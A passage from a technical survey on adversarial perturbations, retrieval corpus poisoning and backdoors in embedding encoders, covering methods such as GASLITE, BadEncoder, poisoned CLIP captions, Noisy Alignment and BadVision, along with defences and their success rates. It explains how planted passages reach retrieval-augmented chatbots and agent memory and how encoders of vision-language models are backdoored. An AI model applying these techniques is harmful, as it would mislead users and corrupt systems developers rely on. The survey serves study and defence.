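The attack also worked on other applications. In a search for photographs of the same Oxford building, mean average precision, which is high when the right pictures come first, fell from 82.1 to 0.6 on the easy set. The largest DINOv2 encoder did slightly better, with a drop from 85.2 to 7.4. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on a version of ImageNet fell from 55.95% to 0.03%. The CIDEr score of PaliGemma's captions, which measures agreement with human-written captions, fell from 131.4 to 16.4, even though the attack ran only the image encoder and not the much larger language model. Answers to questions about the pictures were less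 affected. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 95.9% to 76.0%, but a system can get many of those right without seeing the picture.

These results depend on the attacker having the exact encoder. Pictures altered to fool one encoder only sometimes fooled another, and Pulfer and colleagues found no clear pattern in when they did. Transfer improved with larger changes to the picture and a more elaborate search. At 32 decibels, a typical change of about 6.4 steps, the standard attack on an encoder called iBOT left a DINOv2 classifier with 85.5% accuracy, while a search method designed for transfer left it with 39.2%. Weak transfer is therefore partly due to the attack method and may not last.

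Pulfer and colleagues also acknowledge that their altered pictures don't withstand changes such as resizing or flipping. This matters because many websites resize uploaded pictures.

Developers who adapt a public encoder may get some protection, depending on how they do it. With a frozen DINOv2 encoder, the attack reduced accuracy on a ten-class test to 0.2%. On the same altered pictures, accuracy was 92.4% when the developers had retrained all the encoder's weights for classification, but only 10.4% when they had used LoRA, a popular method that needs less computation because it keeps the original weights and trains small additions to them. Full retraining protects against pictures made with the public version, but the test did not cover an attacker who obtains the retrained weights. Full retraining also loses much of the saving that makes a shared encoder attractive.

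### Redirecting attention

An attacker can also target an earlier stage of the computation. Many image encoders are transformers, networks that use *attention* to decide how much each patch of the picture should draw on every other patch. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* multiplies the attention weights for the original picture by those for the altered one, entry by entry, and makes the sum as small as possible. Wherever the encoder originally paid much attention, it should now pay little. A second term pushes the embedding away from its original position. (The printed formula for the combined attack would pull the embedding back instead, which must be a sign error, given the results.)

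The difference between the two terms was large for captions and small for depth. BLIP-2, a captioning system, had a CIDEr score of 1.29 on clean pictures (PaliGemma's scores are on a scale 100 times larger). Attacking the embedding lowered it to 0.19, and attacking attention lowered it to 0.08. On segmentation with DINOv2 ViT-S, attacking the embedding lowered the score from 0.420 to 0.026, attacking attention lowered it to 0.008, and a specialised attack lowered it to 0.010. For depth estimation, attacking the embedding raised the typical error from 0.49 to 1.44, and attacking attention raised it to 1.50. A specialised attack raised it to 2.60, so the attacks made without knowledge of the task added less than half as much error.

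For classification, however, attacking the embedding worked better than attacking attention, succeeding on 97.9% of pictures compared with 86.4%, both with a smaller budget. An attacker who doesn't know the application can use both terms, which worked about as well as the better one alone on most tasks.

### Passages written to rank first

The image attacks above mostly aim at disruption, but an attacker in text search usually wants a particular passage to appear for particular questions. In *dense retrieval*, the search returns the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. Many chatbots base their answers on text found this way, which is known as retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who can add a web page, a forum comment or a customer-service record to the collection can try to write one that ranks first. Researchers call this "corpus poisoning", but it is a test-time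 attack because the encoder does not train on the new passages.

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, built a passage from two parts: the attacker's message, which stays fixed, and a suffix chosen by a computer search. If the attacker has a sample $Q$ of likely queries, the search maximises

$$\Big(\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q} f(q)\Big)\cdot f(p)$$

where $p$ is the whole passage and $f$ the encoder. The part in brackets is the average of the query embeddings. Taking the dot product with the average gives the same result as averaging the dot products with each query, so one target vector stands in for any number of queries. Text is harder to alter than a picture because words cannot change by a tiny amount. The search therefore uses the encoder's gradients to guess which replacements would help, then tests the most promising ones. If the attacker can add several passages,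 it divides the queries into groups and writes one passage for each.

They tested nine encoders on a collection of 8.8 million passages, with attackers who knew more or less about the queries:

- An attacker who knew the exact query got the passage into first place every time, on every encoder. The message without a suffix never reached the top ten.
- An attacker who knew only the subject, such as Harry Potter, and had a sample of queries about it added ten passages. On six of the nine encoders, at least one of them reached the top ten for more than half of new queries on that subject.
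- An attacker who wanted to appear for queries on any subject added 100 passages and reached the top ten for 5–20% of queries on most encoders.

The shape of the embedding space seems to explain part of the difference between encoders. Ben-Tov and Sharif also calculated how successful an attacker would be if they could insert the ideal vector directly, without finding text for it, and their real passages achieved most of that success. Encoders that give high similarity even to unrelated texts were easier to attack, perhaps because a few passages can then be close to many queries. Encoders that rank by dot product instead of cosine similarity were also more vulnerable, since a dot product grows with the length of the vector and an attacker can make a passage's embedding very long. With one such encoder, Contriever, a single passage reached the top ten for every query on the chosen subjects.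 Many earlier studies had used Contriever, and probably made dense retrieval look more vulnerable than it usually is. These explanations rest on correlations across only nine encoders.

Two case studies tested complete systems. Ben-Tov and Sharif loaded the seven Harry Potter books into OpenWebUI, a chat program, and hid ten passages in the first book. The passages had been written earlier for a different collection. OpenWebUI retrieved at least one of them for 65% of 20 questions about Harry and gave an answer hostile to him for 35%. With the message alone, the figures were 5% and 0%. In a simulated product search, adding ten passages took a fictitious phone brand from no appearances to the top ten for 76.2% of queries, about as often as the iPhone. These tests covered few questions, but in the first, the passages still worked after being cut up and mixed with other text.

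One defence is to filter out passages that show signs of the attack. The computer-chosen suffixes are usually gibberish, and rejecting any passage that was less predictable to a language model than every genuine one stopped the attack. Ben-Tov and Sharif then made their search optimise for fluency as well, and the attack kept most of its success. Rejecting passages with unusually long embedding vectors was more effective. Even after they adapted the attack to this filter, a malicious passage reached the top ten for only 9.6% of queries on a version of Contriever. A fall to 9.6% on such a weak encoder is a good result for the defender, although they present it as a way round the defence. *ProGRank* (2026) lists other defences, including reranking the results and limiting how far retrieved text can influence the answer, and notes that attacks adapted to a defence can weaken many of them.

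Later work covers more targets. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) found that resistance varied widely with the encoder, the collection and the number of planted documents, so using a large language model as the encoder doesn't by itself determine how resistant a retriever is. *Query Obfuscation with Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON)* (2026) describes attacks on the long-term memory of AI agents and on caches that reuse an old answer when a new question has a similar embedding. A planted entry in such a cache can reach other users.

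### What an attacker can do without the weights

Most of these tests are *white-box*, meaning the attacker has the encoder's weights. This is realistic for open encoders such as MiniLM, the default in OpenWebUI, which people had downloaded more than 300 million times by February 2025. A successful white-box attack proves that a harmful input exists within the budget, which refutes a claim that the encoder is safe. It doesn't show how often someone without the weights would find such an input, or whether the input would reach the encoder intact.

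For pictures, the evidence so far suggests that the weights matter a great deal. When pictures that the attention attack had altered for one CLIP model were tried on three other models, only 2.4% to 6.4% failed to retrieve a correct caption as the top result. Even the best competing method reached only 11.2%.

Text encoders are easier to attack without access to the model's internals. *TROPT* (2026) planted ten passages against an open encoder, E5, and against OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which is available only as a paid service. The attacker cannot compute gradients for the OpenAI model, so the search tried random replacements and kept those that raised the similarity. The success rate was 72–76% on both encoders.

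*NONSENSE* (Gupta, 2026) went further and used passages that contained no message. A program started from rows of punctuation, changed one character at a time, and kept a change only if it raised the similarity to a given query. It rejected any string that contained a word from the query. In 32 of 35 combinations of encoder and collection, the resulting gibberish scored higher on average than the best passage that human judges had marked as relevant. Random strings almost never did. A traditional keyword search almost never ranked the gibberish first, so combining keyword and embedding search would be an easy check. The encoder ColBERTv2, which compares a query and a passage in parts instead of reducing each to one vector, was more resistant, with the relevant passage keeping the higher score on five of seven collections.

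Gupta's test is more a diagnosis than a practical attack, because the attacker must know the query and obtain thousands of similarity scores from the targeted encoder. Strings made for one encoder worked poorly on others. An ordinary search engine shows a ranking but not the scores, and it could limit the number of attempts.

### Training encoders to resist

The standard defence against altered inputs is *adversarial training*. At each step, the developer searches for the most harmful change within a size limit and trains the model to handle it. TeCoA applied this method to CLIP using ImageNet's labels. It made the image encoder more robust but distorted embeddings of things that ImageNet doesn't cover, and language models that relied on the encoder then gave worse answers.

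Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, proposed a method called FARE, which needs no labels. It starts from a copy $g$ of the original encoder $f$ and trains the copy to reduce the loss

$$\max_{x'}\ \|g(x')-f(x)\|^2$$

Here $x'$ is any version of the picture $x$ in which no pixel value changes by more than the budget. The loss is small only if the new encoder gives every such version nearly the same embedding that the old encoder gave the clean picture. The clean picture is itself one of those versions, so its embedding changes little. Developers can therefore swap the new encoder into an existing system without retraining the rest, which avoids the main difficulty in hardening systems like PaliGemma. The extra training took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

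Schlarmann and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the swap can affect zero-shot classification. If a picture's embedding moves by 5% of its length, its cosine similarity to any caption changes by at most 0.1. The predicted label can still change, because the picture's similarities to two labels may differ by less than that.

The encoders were tested in LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures. In the targeted test, the attacker tried to make LLaVA produce one of six exact sentences, such as advice to sell stocks, using 25 pictures for each sentence. All the attacks in this table could change each pixel value by up to 4 steps out of 255, and the attacker had the weights of the encoder under test. The number after each method's name is the pixel-change budget used in its training.

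| Encoder | Zero-shot accuracy, clean (%) | Zero-shot accuracy, attacked (%) | LLaVA caption score, clean | LLaVA caption score, attacked | Targeted attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 115.5 | 3.1 | 100 |
| TeCoA, 4 | 54.2 | 31.9 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 0 |
| FARE, 2 | 67.0 | 20.5 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 2.0 |
| FARE, 4 | 61.1 | 32.4 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 0 |

FARE prevented the attacker from making the model give a chosen answer, but attacks still cut caption scores by more than half. It also lowered accuracy on clean pictures, and the drop was much larger for some kinds of picture than the average. With the more robust FARE encoder, accuracy on clean satellite photographs fell from 62.6% to 18.3%.

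The zero in the last column means that one strong search failed in all 150 attempts. A better search might still succeed against FARE. Schlarmann and colleagues found that a shorter search succeeded much less often even against the original CLIP, so testing with a short search can make a weak encoder look safe.

Researchers disagree about what the loss should measure. *Sim-CLIP* (2024) argues that straight-line distance works poorly in spaces with many dimensions and uses cosine similarity instead. Schlarmann and colleagues, who developed FARE, had rejected cosine similarity because it ignores an embedding's length, which systems like LLaVA use. The choice may not matter much. In one comparison from *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), FARE scored 40.9 under attack and Sim-CLIP 40.7. An encoder from larger-scale adversarial training scored 57.8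 under attack, and on clean images it scored 72.4 to FARE's 67.1.

FARE's successors also differ on whether to use text in training again. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) uses varied descriptions of each class and reports average zero-shot robustness 15.9% to 17.5% above FARE's, though FARE kept the highest clean accuracy. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines TeCoA's use of text with FARE's use of images. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) trains on web pictures with CLIP's original contrastive loss, but had to add a penalty for moving embeddings too far, which is close to FARE's idea. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports a mean gain of 6.4% over FARE when each pixel value can change by only one step. These figures come from different training data and perturbation budgets, so they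 can't be used to rank the methods, and none is evidence of robustness without a trade-off.

### Autoencoders with a guarantee

After adversarial training, someone may still find a better attack. A certificate rules this out for every change within a stated size limit. For autoencoders, *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) defined robustness by how much a change to the input can alter the reconstructed image. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (Barrett, Camuto and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a training method that limits the Lipschitz constants of the encoder and decoder. These constants cap how much the output can change for a given change in the input, so a developer can choose a level of robustness before training.

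*Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for such limits on the network's design. A variational autoencoder turns an input into a bell curve of possible embeddings and draws one at random, so an attacker who can choose among many inputs can produce many different bell curves. Xu and colleagues look for a region $S$ of the embedding space that contains at least a share $1-\delta$ of each curve. Whichever input within the budget the attacker picks, the embedding then falls in $S$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. They prove that the decoder's largest error anywhere in $S$ is therefore an upper limit on the error with at least that probability.

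Suppose, as a made-up example, that the embedding is a single number and that, for all permitted changes to a picture, the encoder's bell curve has a mean between 0.9 and 1.1 and a standard deviation of at most 0.1. A bell curve has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean, so the region from 0.704 to 1.296 contains at least 95% of each curve. If the decoder multiplies the number by 100 to get a pixel's brightness, and the correct brightness is 100, the error is at most 29.6 with probability at least 95%. In a real network, the method tracks such intervals through every layer, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the final limit on the error.

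The intervals grow as they pass through the layers, so the calculated limit can be much larger than any error an attacker could cause. In tests on images and wireless signals, Xu and colleagues report much lower guaranteed limits on error, with slightly worse ordinary performance. Their guarantee limits only the size of the output error, and a small error in the wrong place can still change what a picture means. It also covers only inputs within the budget. The planted passages in text search have no such limit, because the attacker writes them from scratch.

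## Experiments that plant backdoors in encoders

Unlike the altered pictures and planted passages above, a backdoor changes the encoder itself, and afterwards one trigger works on almost any picture. Planting a backdoor in an ordinary classifier is simple for someone who can edit its labelled training data. The attacker adds a small patch to some pictures and labels them all "dog", and the classifier learns that the patch means dog. A contrastively trained encoder learns from which items appear together instead of from labels, but an attacker can also manipulate which items appear together.

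Suppose some dog photographs in the training set have a coloured patch in one corner. Training takes two random crops from each photograph, and sometimes one crop contains the patch and some lawn while the other contains the dog's head. Because both crops come from the same photograph, moving their embeddings closer together lowers the loss. After training on enough of these photographs, the encoder places almost any image with the patch among the dog images. A developer who then trains a classifier on the embeddings of clean, correctly labelled pictures also gets the backdoor, because the classifier correctly learns to label that region of the embedding space "dog".

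When a patch appears in both crops, the encoder can instead use it as an easy way to match them, much like the colour shortcut in SimCLR, and may start to group pictures by patch rather than by content. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) points out that in both cases the attack changes the geometry of the embedding space, not just a classifier's decision rule. Researchers have since extended such attacks to graphs and to federated learning, in which many parties train one model together.

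### Poisoned captions

CLIP-style training pairs each image with a caption instead of a second crop of the same image, so an attacker can state the false association in words. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) studies an attacker who can only add image-caption pairs to the training data.

Carlini and Terzis's simplest attack targets a single picture and needs no trigger. The attacker chooses a picture and a wrong class, such as "basketball", and adds several copies of the picture to the training data with captions that mention basketball. They tried this on Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3 million captioned pictures from the web. Three poisoned pairs, 0.0001% of the data, made a zero-shot classifier choose the attacker's label out of 1,000 in 40% of the trained models. In a collection of 15 million pictures, 15 poisoned pairs succeeded 20% of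 the time.

To plant a backdoor, the attacker puts the same patch on many different pictures and gives each one a caption about the target class. With 300 such pairs in a training set of 3 million, a poison rate of 0.01%, the attack succeeded 50% of the time. Earlier attacks on labelled data without false labels needed a rate of about 1%. In a poisoned encoder, the embeddings of two random pictures with the patch had an average cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 without it.

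This attack is harder than mislabelling in one respect. CLIP trains its image and text encoders together, so it can match a patched picture to the caption "a basketball game" either by moving the picture's embedding towards basketball, as the attacker intends, or by moving the caption's embedding towards the picture. Carlini and Terzis therefore used many different captions, because moving the embedding of one kind of picture is easier than moving the embeddings of hundreds of sentences.

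The number of poisoned pairs seemed to matter more than their share of the data. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the encoder was trained on 50,000 pictures or 3 million, although the poison rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 pairs, it weakened once the collection grew past a million. If the pattern continued, an attacker would need far fewer than 40,000 pairs (0.01% of the data) to poison a collection of 400 million like CLIP's, but the experiment did not test collections larger than 3 million. Larger encoders were easier to attack. One with a million parameters never acquired the backdoor, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million always did.

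The 50% success rate applies to zero-shot classification. When Carlini and Terzis instead trained a classifier on the poisoned encoder's embeddings, the backdoor sometimes failed even though it worked in the zero-shot classifier, and they could not explain why.

### Poisoned pictures without captions

Saha and colleagues (2022) showed that an attacker doesn't need captions. They pasted a trigger onto pictures of the target class in an unlabelled training set. In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025), Chen, Gui and colleagues repeated this attack on ImageNet-100, a set of roughly 130,000 pictures in 100 classes. They poisoned about 650 pictures, which is 0.5% of the set but about half of the target class. The attack success rate was between 34% and 70%, depending on the training method.

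The attack succeeded only 24.8% of the time against an ordinary classifier trained on the same poisoned pictures with their correct labels, so training without labels was more vulnerable on this dataset. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the attack succeeded more often against the ordinary classifier (80.9%) than against the contrastive encoders (40% to 69%).

*PoisonedEncoder* (2022), by Liu, Jia and Gong, also poisons unlabelled pictures, but it is a targeted attack like the one with the basketball captions. It aims to make downstream classifiers misclassify pictures the attacker has chosen, so those pictures need no trigger.

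### Editing the weights

An attacker who publishes an encoder can skip the training data and change the weights directly. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, start from a clean encoder $f$ and train a backdoored copy $f'$. The attacker needs a collection of unlabelled pictures $x$ and at least one *reference picture* $r$ of the target class, such as a truck. Writing $x \oplus e$ for a picture with the trigger added and $s$ for cosine similarity, the loss is

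$$-\,\mathbb{E}_x\, s\big(f'(x\oplus e),\,f'(r)\big)\;-\;\lambda_1\, s\big(f'(r),\,f(r)\big)\;-\;\lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_x\, s\big(f'(x),\,f(x)\big)$$

The first term moves every picture with the trigger to the reference picture's position. The second keeps the reference picture where the clean encoder put it, among the other trucks. The third keeps the embeddings of clean pictures unchanged, so downstream models stay accurate and nobody becomes suspicious.

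Jia and colleagues trained small SimCLR encoders on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, another set of everyday objects. They planted backdoors in the encoders and built classifiers for other datasets on top. The attack succeeded on 95.0% to 99.7% of pictures with the trigger, and accuracy on clean pictures usually changed by less than one percentage point. This attack has no poison rate because the attacker doesn't touch anyone else's training data. It also worked on CLIP and on an encoder that Google had released.

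Some of this success would have occurred without a backdoor. In the test on house numbers, a classifier built on the clean encoder already gave the attacker's answer, "one", for 38% to 46% of pictures with the trigger, because one is the most common digit in that dataset. On traffic signs, the clean encoder's rate was below 3%, so the attack's success rate there is much better evidence that the backdoor worked.

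All three terms of the loss were necessary. Without the second, the attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 59.2%. Without the third, it fell to 9.1%, and accuracy on clean pictures dropped from 76% to 50%. The choice of unlabelled pictures mattered less. With STL-10 as the downstream task, the attack still succeeded 98.2% of the time when the attacker used only photographs of food.

The attack's success can depend on the choice of reference picture. With one photograph of a truck, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time, but with two others it succeeded only 11.6% and 0.2% of the time. Jia and colleagues explain that the downstream classifier must recognise the reference picture as a truck, or it will assign images containing the trigger to some other class. The attacker doesn't control that classifier, but the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time when it used all three photographs together.

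### Getting the effect of edited weights from data alone

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced Noisy Alignment, an attack meant to match BadEncoder's success by changing only the training data. They start from a weakness in Saha and colleagues' method, which puts the trigger only on pictures of the target class. If that class is dogs and an attacker later adds the trigger to a picture of a panda, the panda's own features may dominate the embedding and keep it away from those of the dogs. BadEncoder avoids this by training on triggers pasted onto all kinds of pictures, so the encoder learns to ignore what surrounds the trigger.

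To describe this, they split a triggered picture's embedding $v$ into two parts. One part, of length $\alpha$, points towards the embedding of a reference picture. The rest, $v_\perp$, is at right angles to it and contains the panda. The cosine similarity with the reference is then

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2+\|v_\perp\|^2}}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $v_\perp$ has length 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. Halving $v_\perp$ raises it to 0.83 with $\alpha$ unchanged. Chen and colleagues argue that earlier data-only attacks increased $\alpha$ but did too little to shrink $v_\perp$. Their argument depends on how well the attack works, because the formula alone can't establish it. Only the ratio of the two lengths affects the similarity, so increasing one is equivalent to shrinking the other.

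The researchers developed the attack in two stages. They first applied the ordinary contrastive loss to mismatched pairs, with an arbitrary image containing the trigger as one view and an image of the target class as the other. This worked about as well as BadEncoder on ImageNet-100, but the attacker has to insert the pairs during training. They then found that the attacker could prepare the pairs in advance by placing the two images side by side in a single file and adding it to the training set. Random cropping sometimes takes one view from each half, and the training program treats these views as a genuine pair.

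A simplified calculation shows how often this can happen. Suppose both pictures are squares with sides of 1, and each crop is a square with sides of 0.5. A random crop then lies entirely within a given picture with probability (1 − 0.5)/(2 − 0.5), or one third. The two crops lie in different pictures with probability 2 × 1/3 × 1/3, or about 22%. The useful share is smaller because one crop must also contain the trigger, but training takes new crops of every image in each of several hundred passes through the data.

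The table gives attack success rates on ImageNet-100 for four training methods. The data-only attacks poisoned about 650 pictures.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | MoCo v2 (%) | BYOL (%) | SimSiam (%) | SimCLR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | Data | 50.9 | 70.2 | 51.2 | 33.9 |
| CorruptEncoder | Data | 55.1 | 20.4 | 26.1 | 42.1 |
| Noisy Alignment | Data | 84.8 | 71.4 | 97.1 | 64.8 |
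| Pairs inserted during training | Training | 97.3 | 98.5 | 96.1 | 97.7 |
| BadEncoder | Weights | 97.1 | 98.4 | 94.2 | 95.1 |

Noisy Alignment closed most of the gap for two of the training methods but hardly improved on the older attack for BYOL. A rival attack, BLTO, succeeded more often on BYOL (77.6%), but its trigger resembles the target class and can work even on a clean encoder. Subtracting those cases leaves 47.1%. On CIFAR-10, Noisy Alignment succeeded 73% to 86% of the time, but it poisoned about 2,500 of the 50,000 training images, which is a rate of 5% rather than the 0.5% stated in the paper.

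Chen and colleagues also adapted the attack to CLIP by pairing triggered pictures with captions of the target class. With 250 poisoned pairs, it succeeded on every test picture. The paper gives the poison rate as 0.05%, but 250 out of 50,000 is 0.5%. That is 50 times the rate at which Carlini and Terzis reached 50% success, so the two results are not evidence that the newer method is stronger for captioned data. Chen and colleagues also tried putting poisons made for image-only training into CLIP's data. The simpler poisons of Saha and colleagues succeeded 99.9% of the time, and Chen and colleagues' own succeeded 91.3% of the time.

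An attacker who controls only the data also can't decide when training stops. CorruptEncoder reached success rates of 60% to 80% within the first 50 to 100 passes through the data, but further training often weakened the backdoor.

Defenders can stop Noisy Alignment by training without random cropping, which the attack relies on. This reduced the attack's success from 82.3% to 0.9%, but accuracy on clean pictures fell from 66.1% to 36.1% because the encoder needs cropping to learn well. Training a new encoder to imitate the poisoned one on clean pictures brought success below 1%, again with a large loss of accuracy. Searching for the poisoned pictures worked badly. With MoCo v2, a method called PatchSearch discarded 38,710 pictures, about 30% of the dataset, but caught less than half of the poisoned ones, and the attack still succeeded 61% of the time.

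### A backdoor without a classifier

Clustering programs sort unlabelled pictures into groups, so an attacker has no class label to target. In deep contrastive clustering, one part of the loss brings two views of the same picture closer together, and another part pushes both views into the same group. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) exploits both parts. A patch that survives in both views becomes an easy feature to match, so pictures with the same patch move closer together. The second part of the loss then pushes these pictures into the same group.

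In the main experiments, each class of pictures had its own patch during training. At test time, each picture got the wrong patch, so a picture of a car might get the patch that had marked ships. The experiments used three datasets of 13,000 to 19,500 pictures and replaced between 5% and 20% of the training pictures with patched versions. These poison rates are far higher than those for CLIP, although 5% of such small datasets is only 650 to 975 pictures.

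The table gives two scores from 0 to 100 for the groups that the program finds. Accuracy requires matching each group to a class. Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much a picture's group reveals about its class, without requiring that matching. The study does not report an attack success rate.

| Dataset | Poison rate (%) | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, triggered | NMI, clean | NMI, triggered |
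|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | 5 | 88.9 | 86.8 | 85.7 | 78.7 |
| ImageNet-10 | 20 | 90.2 | 58.4 | 87.2 | 36.8 |
| ImageNet-Dogs | 5 | 40.5 | 16.7 | 42.3 | 10.1 |
| ImageNet-Dogs | 20 | 35.1 | 7.2 | 41.4 | 0.6 |
| STL-10 | 5 | 78.7 | 9.3 | 70.7 | 35.1 |
| STL-10 | 20 | 74.5 | 8.4 | 68.5 | 14.4 |

The patches lowered the accuracy of a model trained on clean data by at most half a point, so the damage to the poisoned model comes from what it learned during training.

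The accuracy figures for STL-10 probably overstate the damage. With ten groups and ten classes, the best matching between them always gives an accuracy of at least 10%, because that is the average over all possible matchings. The scores of 9.3% and 8.4% are lower, so Zhou and colleagues must have kept a matching made beforehand, unless the figures contain an error. Under a fixed matching, a trigger that made all cars and ships swap groups would reduce accuracy on both to zero, even though the program would still separate them perfectly. Such swaps don't affect NMI, and by that measure the attack with a 5% poison rate destroyed about half of the grouping on STL-10 and little of it on ImageNet-10.

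Zhou and colleagues describe an attacker who can change training pictures but has no labels. Giving each class its own patch requires knowing which pictures belong to which class, so the attacker in the main results must at least be able to sort the pictures by eye. When they poisoned only one class of ImageNet-10 and then put its patch on pictures from the other classes, accuracy fell from 89.3% to 80.5%. When they used patches for every class at the same poison rate of 10%, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 73.3%.

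The attack also worked on three other clustering programs, cutting their accuracy from around 90% to between 29% and 71% at a 10% poison rate. As a defence, Zhou and colleagues trained the poisoned program to imitate a clean one on a small set of clean pictures. This raised accuracy on triggered pictures from 73.3% to 85.8%, close to the 89.0% of a program that was never poisoned. But a defender who already has a clean program for the same task could use that instead, unless it performs much worse.

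### Backdoored encoders inside vision-language models

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) introduces BadVision, an attack that plants a backdoor in the image encoder of a vision-language model such as PaliGemma. The attack is meant to make the model describe something the attacker has chosen, such as a piece of misinformation, when a picture contains the trigger. On clean pictures, the model should perform as well as one built on the clean encoder.

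Like BadEncoder, BadVision needs control of the encoder's weights. The attacker uses a collection of pictures to alter a clean encoder, then publishes the altered version. The language model is unchanged, so a developer who inspects or retrains only the language model would not remove the backdoor. The earlier attack on PaliGemma's captions needed a new calculation for each picture, but an attacker who has planted a backdoor can use the same trigger on any picture. BadVision's trigger is meant to be invisible to people, unlike the patches in most of the experiments above.

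A backdoor is harder to assess in a model that writes text than in a classifier. A classifier either gives the target label or doesn't, but a description can be partly true, so researchers have to decide how much of the attacker's content it must contain for the attack to count as a success.

### Checking an encoder against trusted ones

The Platonic Defense (2026) is designed for people who receive a finished encoder and can't inspect its training. It is the method for which Chen and colleagues proved the energy gap described earlier. They tested it against other attacks as well as their own, Noisy Alignment, which also has Tuo Chen as first author.

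The trusted reference encoders are normally DINOv2 and SigLIP2's image encoder. A network scores how well the suspect embedding fits the reference embeddings. It is trained only on clean images, to distinguish between sets of embeddings that come from one image and sets that mix several images, so the defender needs no labels and no examples of the attack.

A second network repairs the suspect embedding. During training, it receives a clean embedding $S$ with random noise added, together with the references' embeddings $R$ of the same picture, and learns to recover $S$. If $D$ is the network, $\epsilon$ the noise and $\sigma$ its strength, training reduces the average of

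$$\|D(S+\sigma\epsilon,\,R)-S\|^2$$

at many noise strengths, each with its own weight. At test time, the network moves the suspect embedding step by step towards one that fits what the references show. If the trigger has put a panda among the dogs but both references indicate a panda, the repair should move it back.

Chen and colleagues tested this on nine backdoors and five kinds of test-time perturbation, using ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The AUC in the table is the probability that an attacked picture scores as more suspicious than a clean one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other figures are percentages, averaged over the attacks in each row. "Before" and "after" refer to the repair.

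| Attacks | Accuracy on attacked pictures, before → after | ASR, before → after | Accuracy on clean pictures, after | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 backdoors in an image encoder | 0.6 → 66.5 | 99.2 → 3.4 | 77.5 | 0.94 |
| 2 backdoors in CLIP | 0.4 → 54.8 | 98.8 → 0.0 | 64.0 | 0.95 |
| 5 test-time perturbations | 0.4 → 63.7 | 99.6 → 36.3 | 78.6 | 0.76 |

For the backdoors in the image encoder, the repair slightly raised accuracy on clean pictures, perhaps because the references are newer encoders and added information that the suspect encoder lacked. One rival defence left the attacks almost fully effective, and another stopped most of them but lost most of the accuracy on clean pictures. The test-time perturbations aimed only to cause some error, so their success rate counts every wrong answer, including the errors that would have occurred without an attack (about 21% of all answers).

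Noisy Alignment was the hardest backdoor to repair. It still succeeded on 18.2% of triggered pictures, and the classifier recognised only 45.8% of them correctly. Training detection and repair together improved these figures to 4.2% and 59.6%.

Repair looks more practical than detection. Suppose that 100 of a million uploaded pictures contain a trigger, and that a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 10% of clean pictures, roughly the performance in the table. It would flag 90 attacks and about 100,000 harmless pictures. A defender can instead repair every picture without deciding which are suspicious, because repair does so little harm to clean ones. The drawback is computation, since each picture has to go through several encoders and then dozens of times through the repair network. Faster two-step versions still worked against a CLIP backdoor, but accuracy on pictures attacked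 with Noisy Alignment fell to 11.2%.

The tests are less informative about attackers who control only the data. For the seven backdoors in the image encoder, Chen and colleagues took a finished encoder and trained it further with a loss that acts directly on the embeddings of triggered pictures. They did this even for attacks designed for someone without access to training, such as Noisy Alignment. This probably explains why the undefended attacks succeeded 99.2% of the time on average, well above most of the data-only results on ImageNet-100. Poisoned data alone may shift embeddings less, and a smaller shift could be harder to detect. The CLIP tests are closer to a data-only attack, because they poisoned captions and then continued CLIP's usual training.

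The two networks were also trained on pictures from ImageNet, the same source as the test pictures, so the results may not carry over to X-rays or satellite photographs. Since few ImageNet pictures resemble any one target class, the averages provide little evidence about the earlier problem of triggers that cause dogs to be classified as cats.

In a separate test with four references, Chen and colleagues simulated an attacker who had also corrupted some of them. With all four intact, accuracy on clean pictures was 62.5% and no attack succeeded. Corrupting any one of DINOv2, AIMv2 or VLM2Vec made little difference, but when SigLIP2 alone was corrupted, 25.7% of attacks succeeded and accuracy fell to 32.7%. When two references were corrupted, the attack success rate was 46% to 78% if the pair included SigLIP2 and at most 0.5% if it did not. The repair network evidently relied much more on SigLIP2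 than on the others, so adding more references does not protect a defender whose most influential one is corrupted.

A defender who trusts two good public encoders could also discard the suspect encoder and use the public ones instead. The repair is most useful when existing classifiers and search indexes depend on the suspect encoder, because the repaired embeddings work with those systems without retraining.

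## Experiments that make an encoder biased or leak its training data

Besides planting backdoors that cause wrong answers, attackers can pursue aims that barely affect accuracy. They may try to make embeddings reveal more about people's sex or age, which lets downstream models discriminate, or tamper with a model so that it leaks the private data someone later trains it on.

### Fair representation learning

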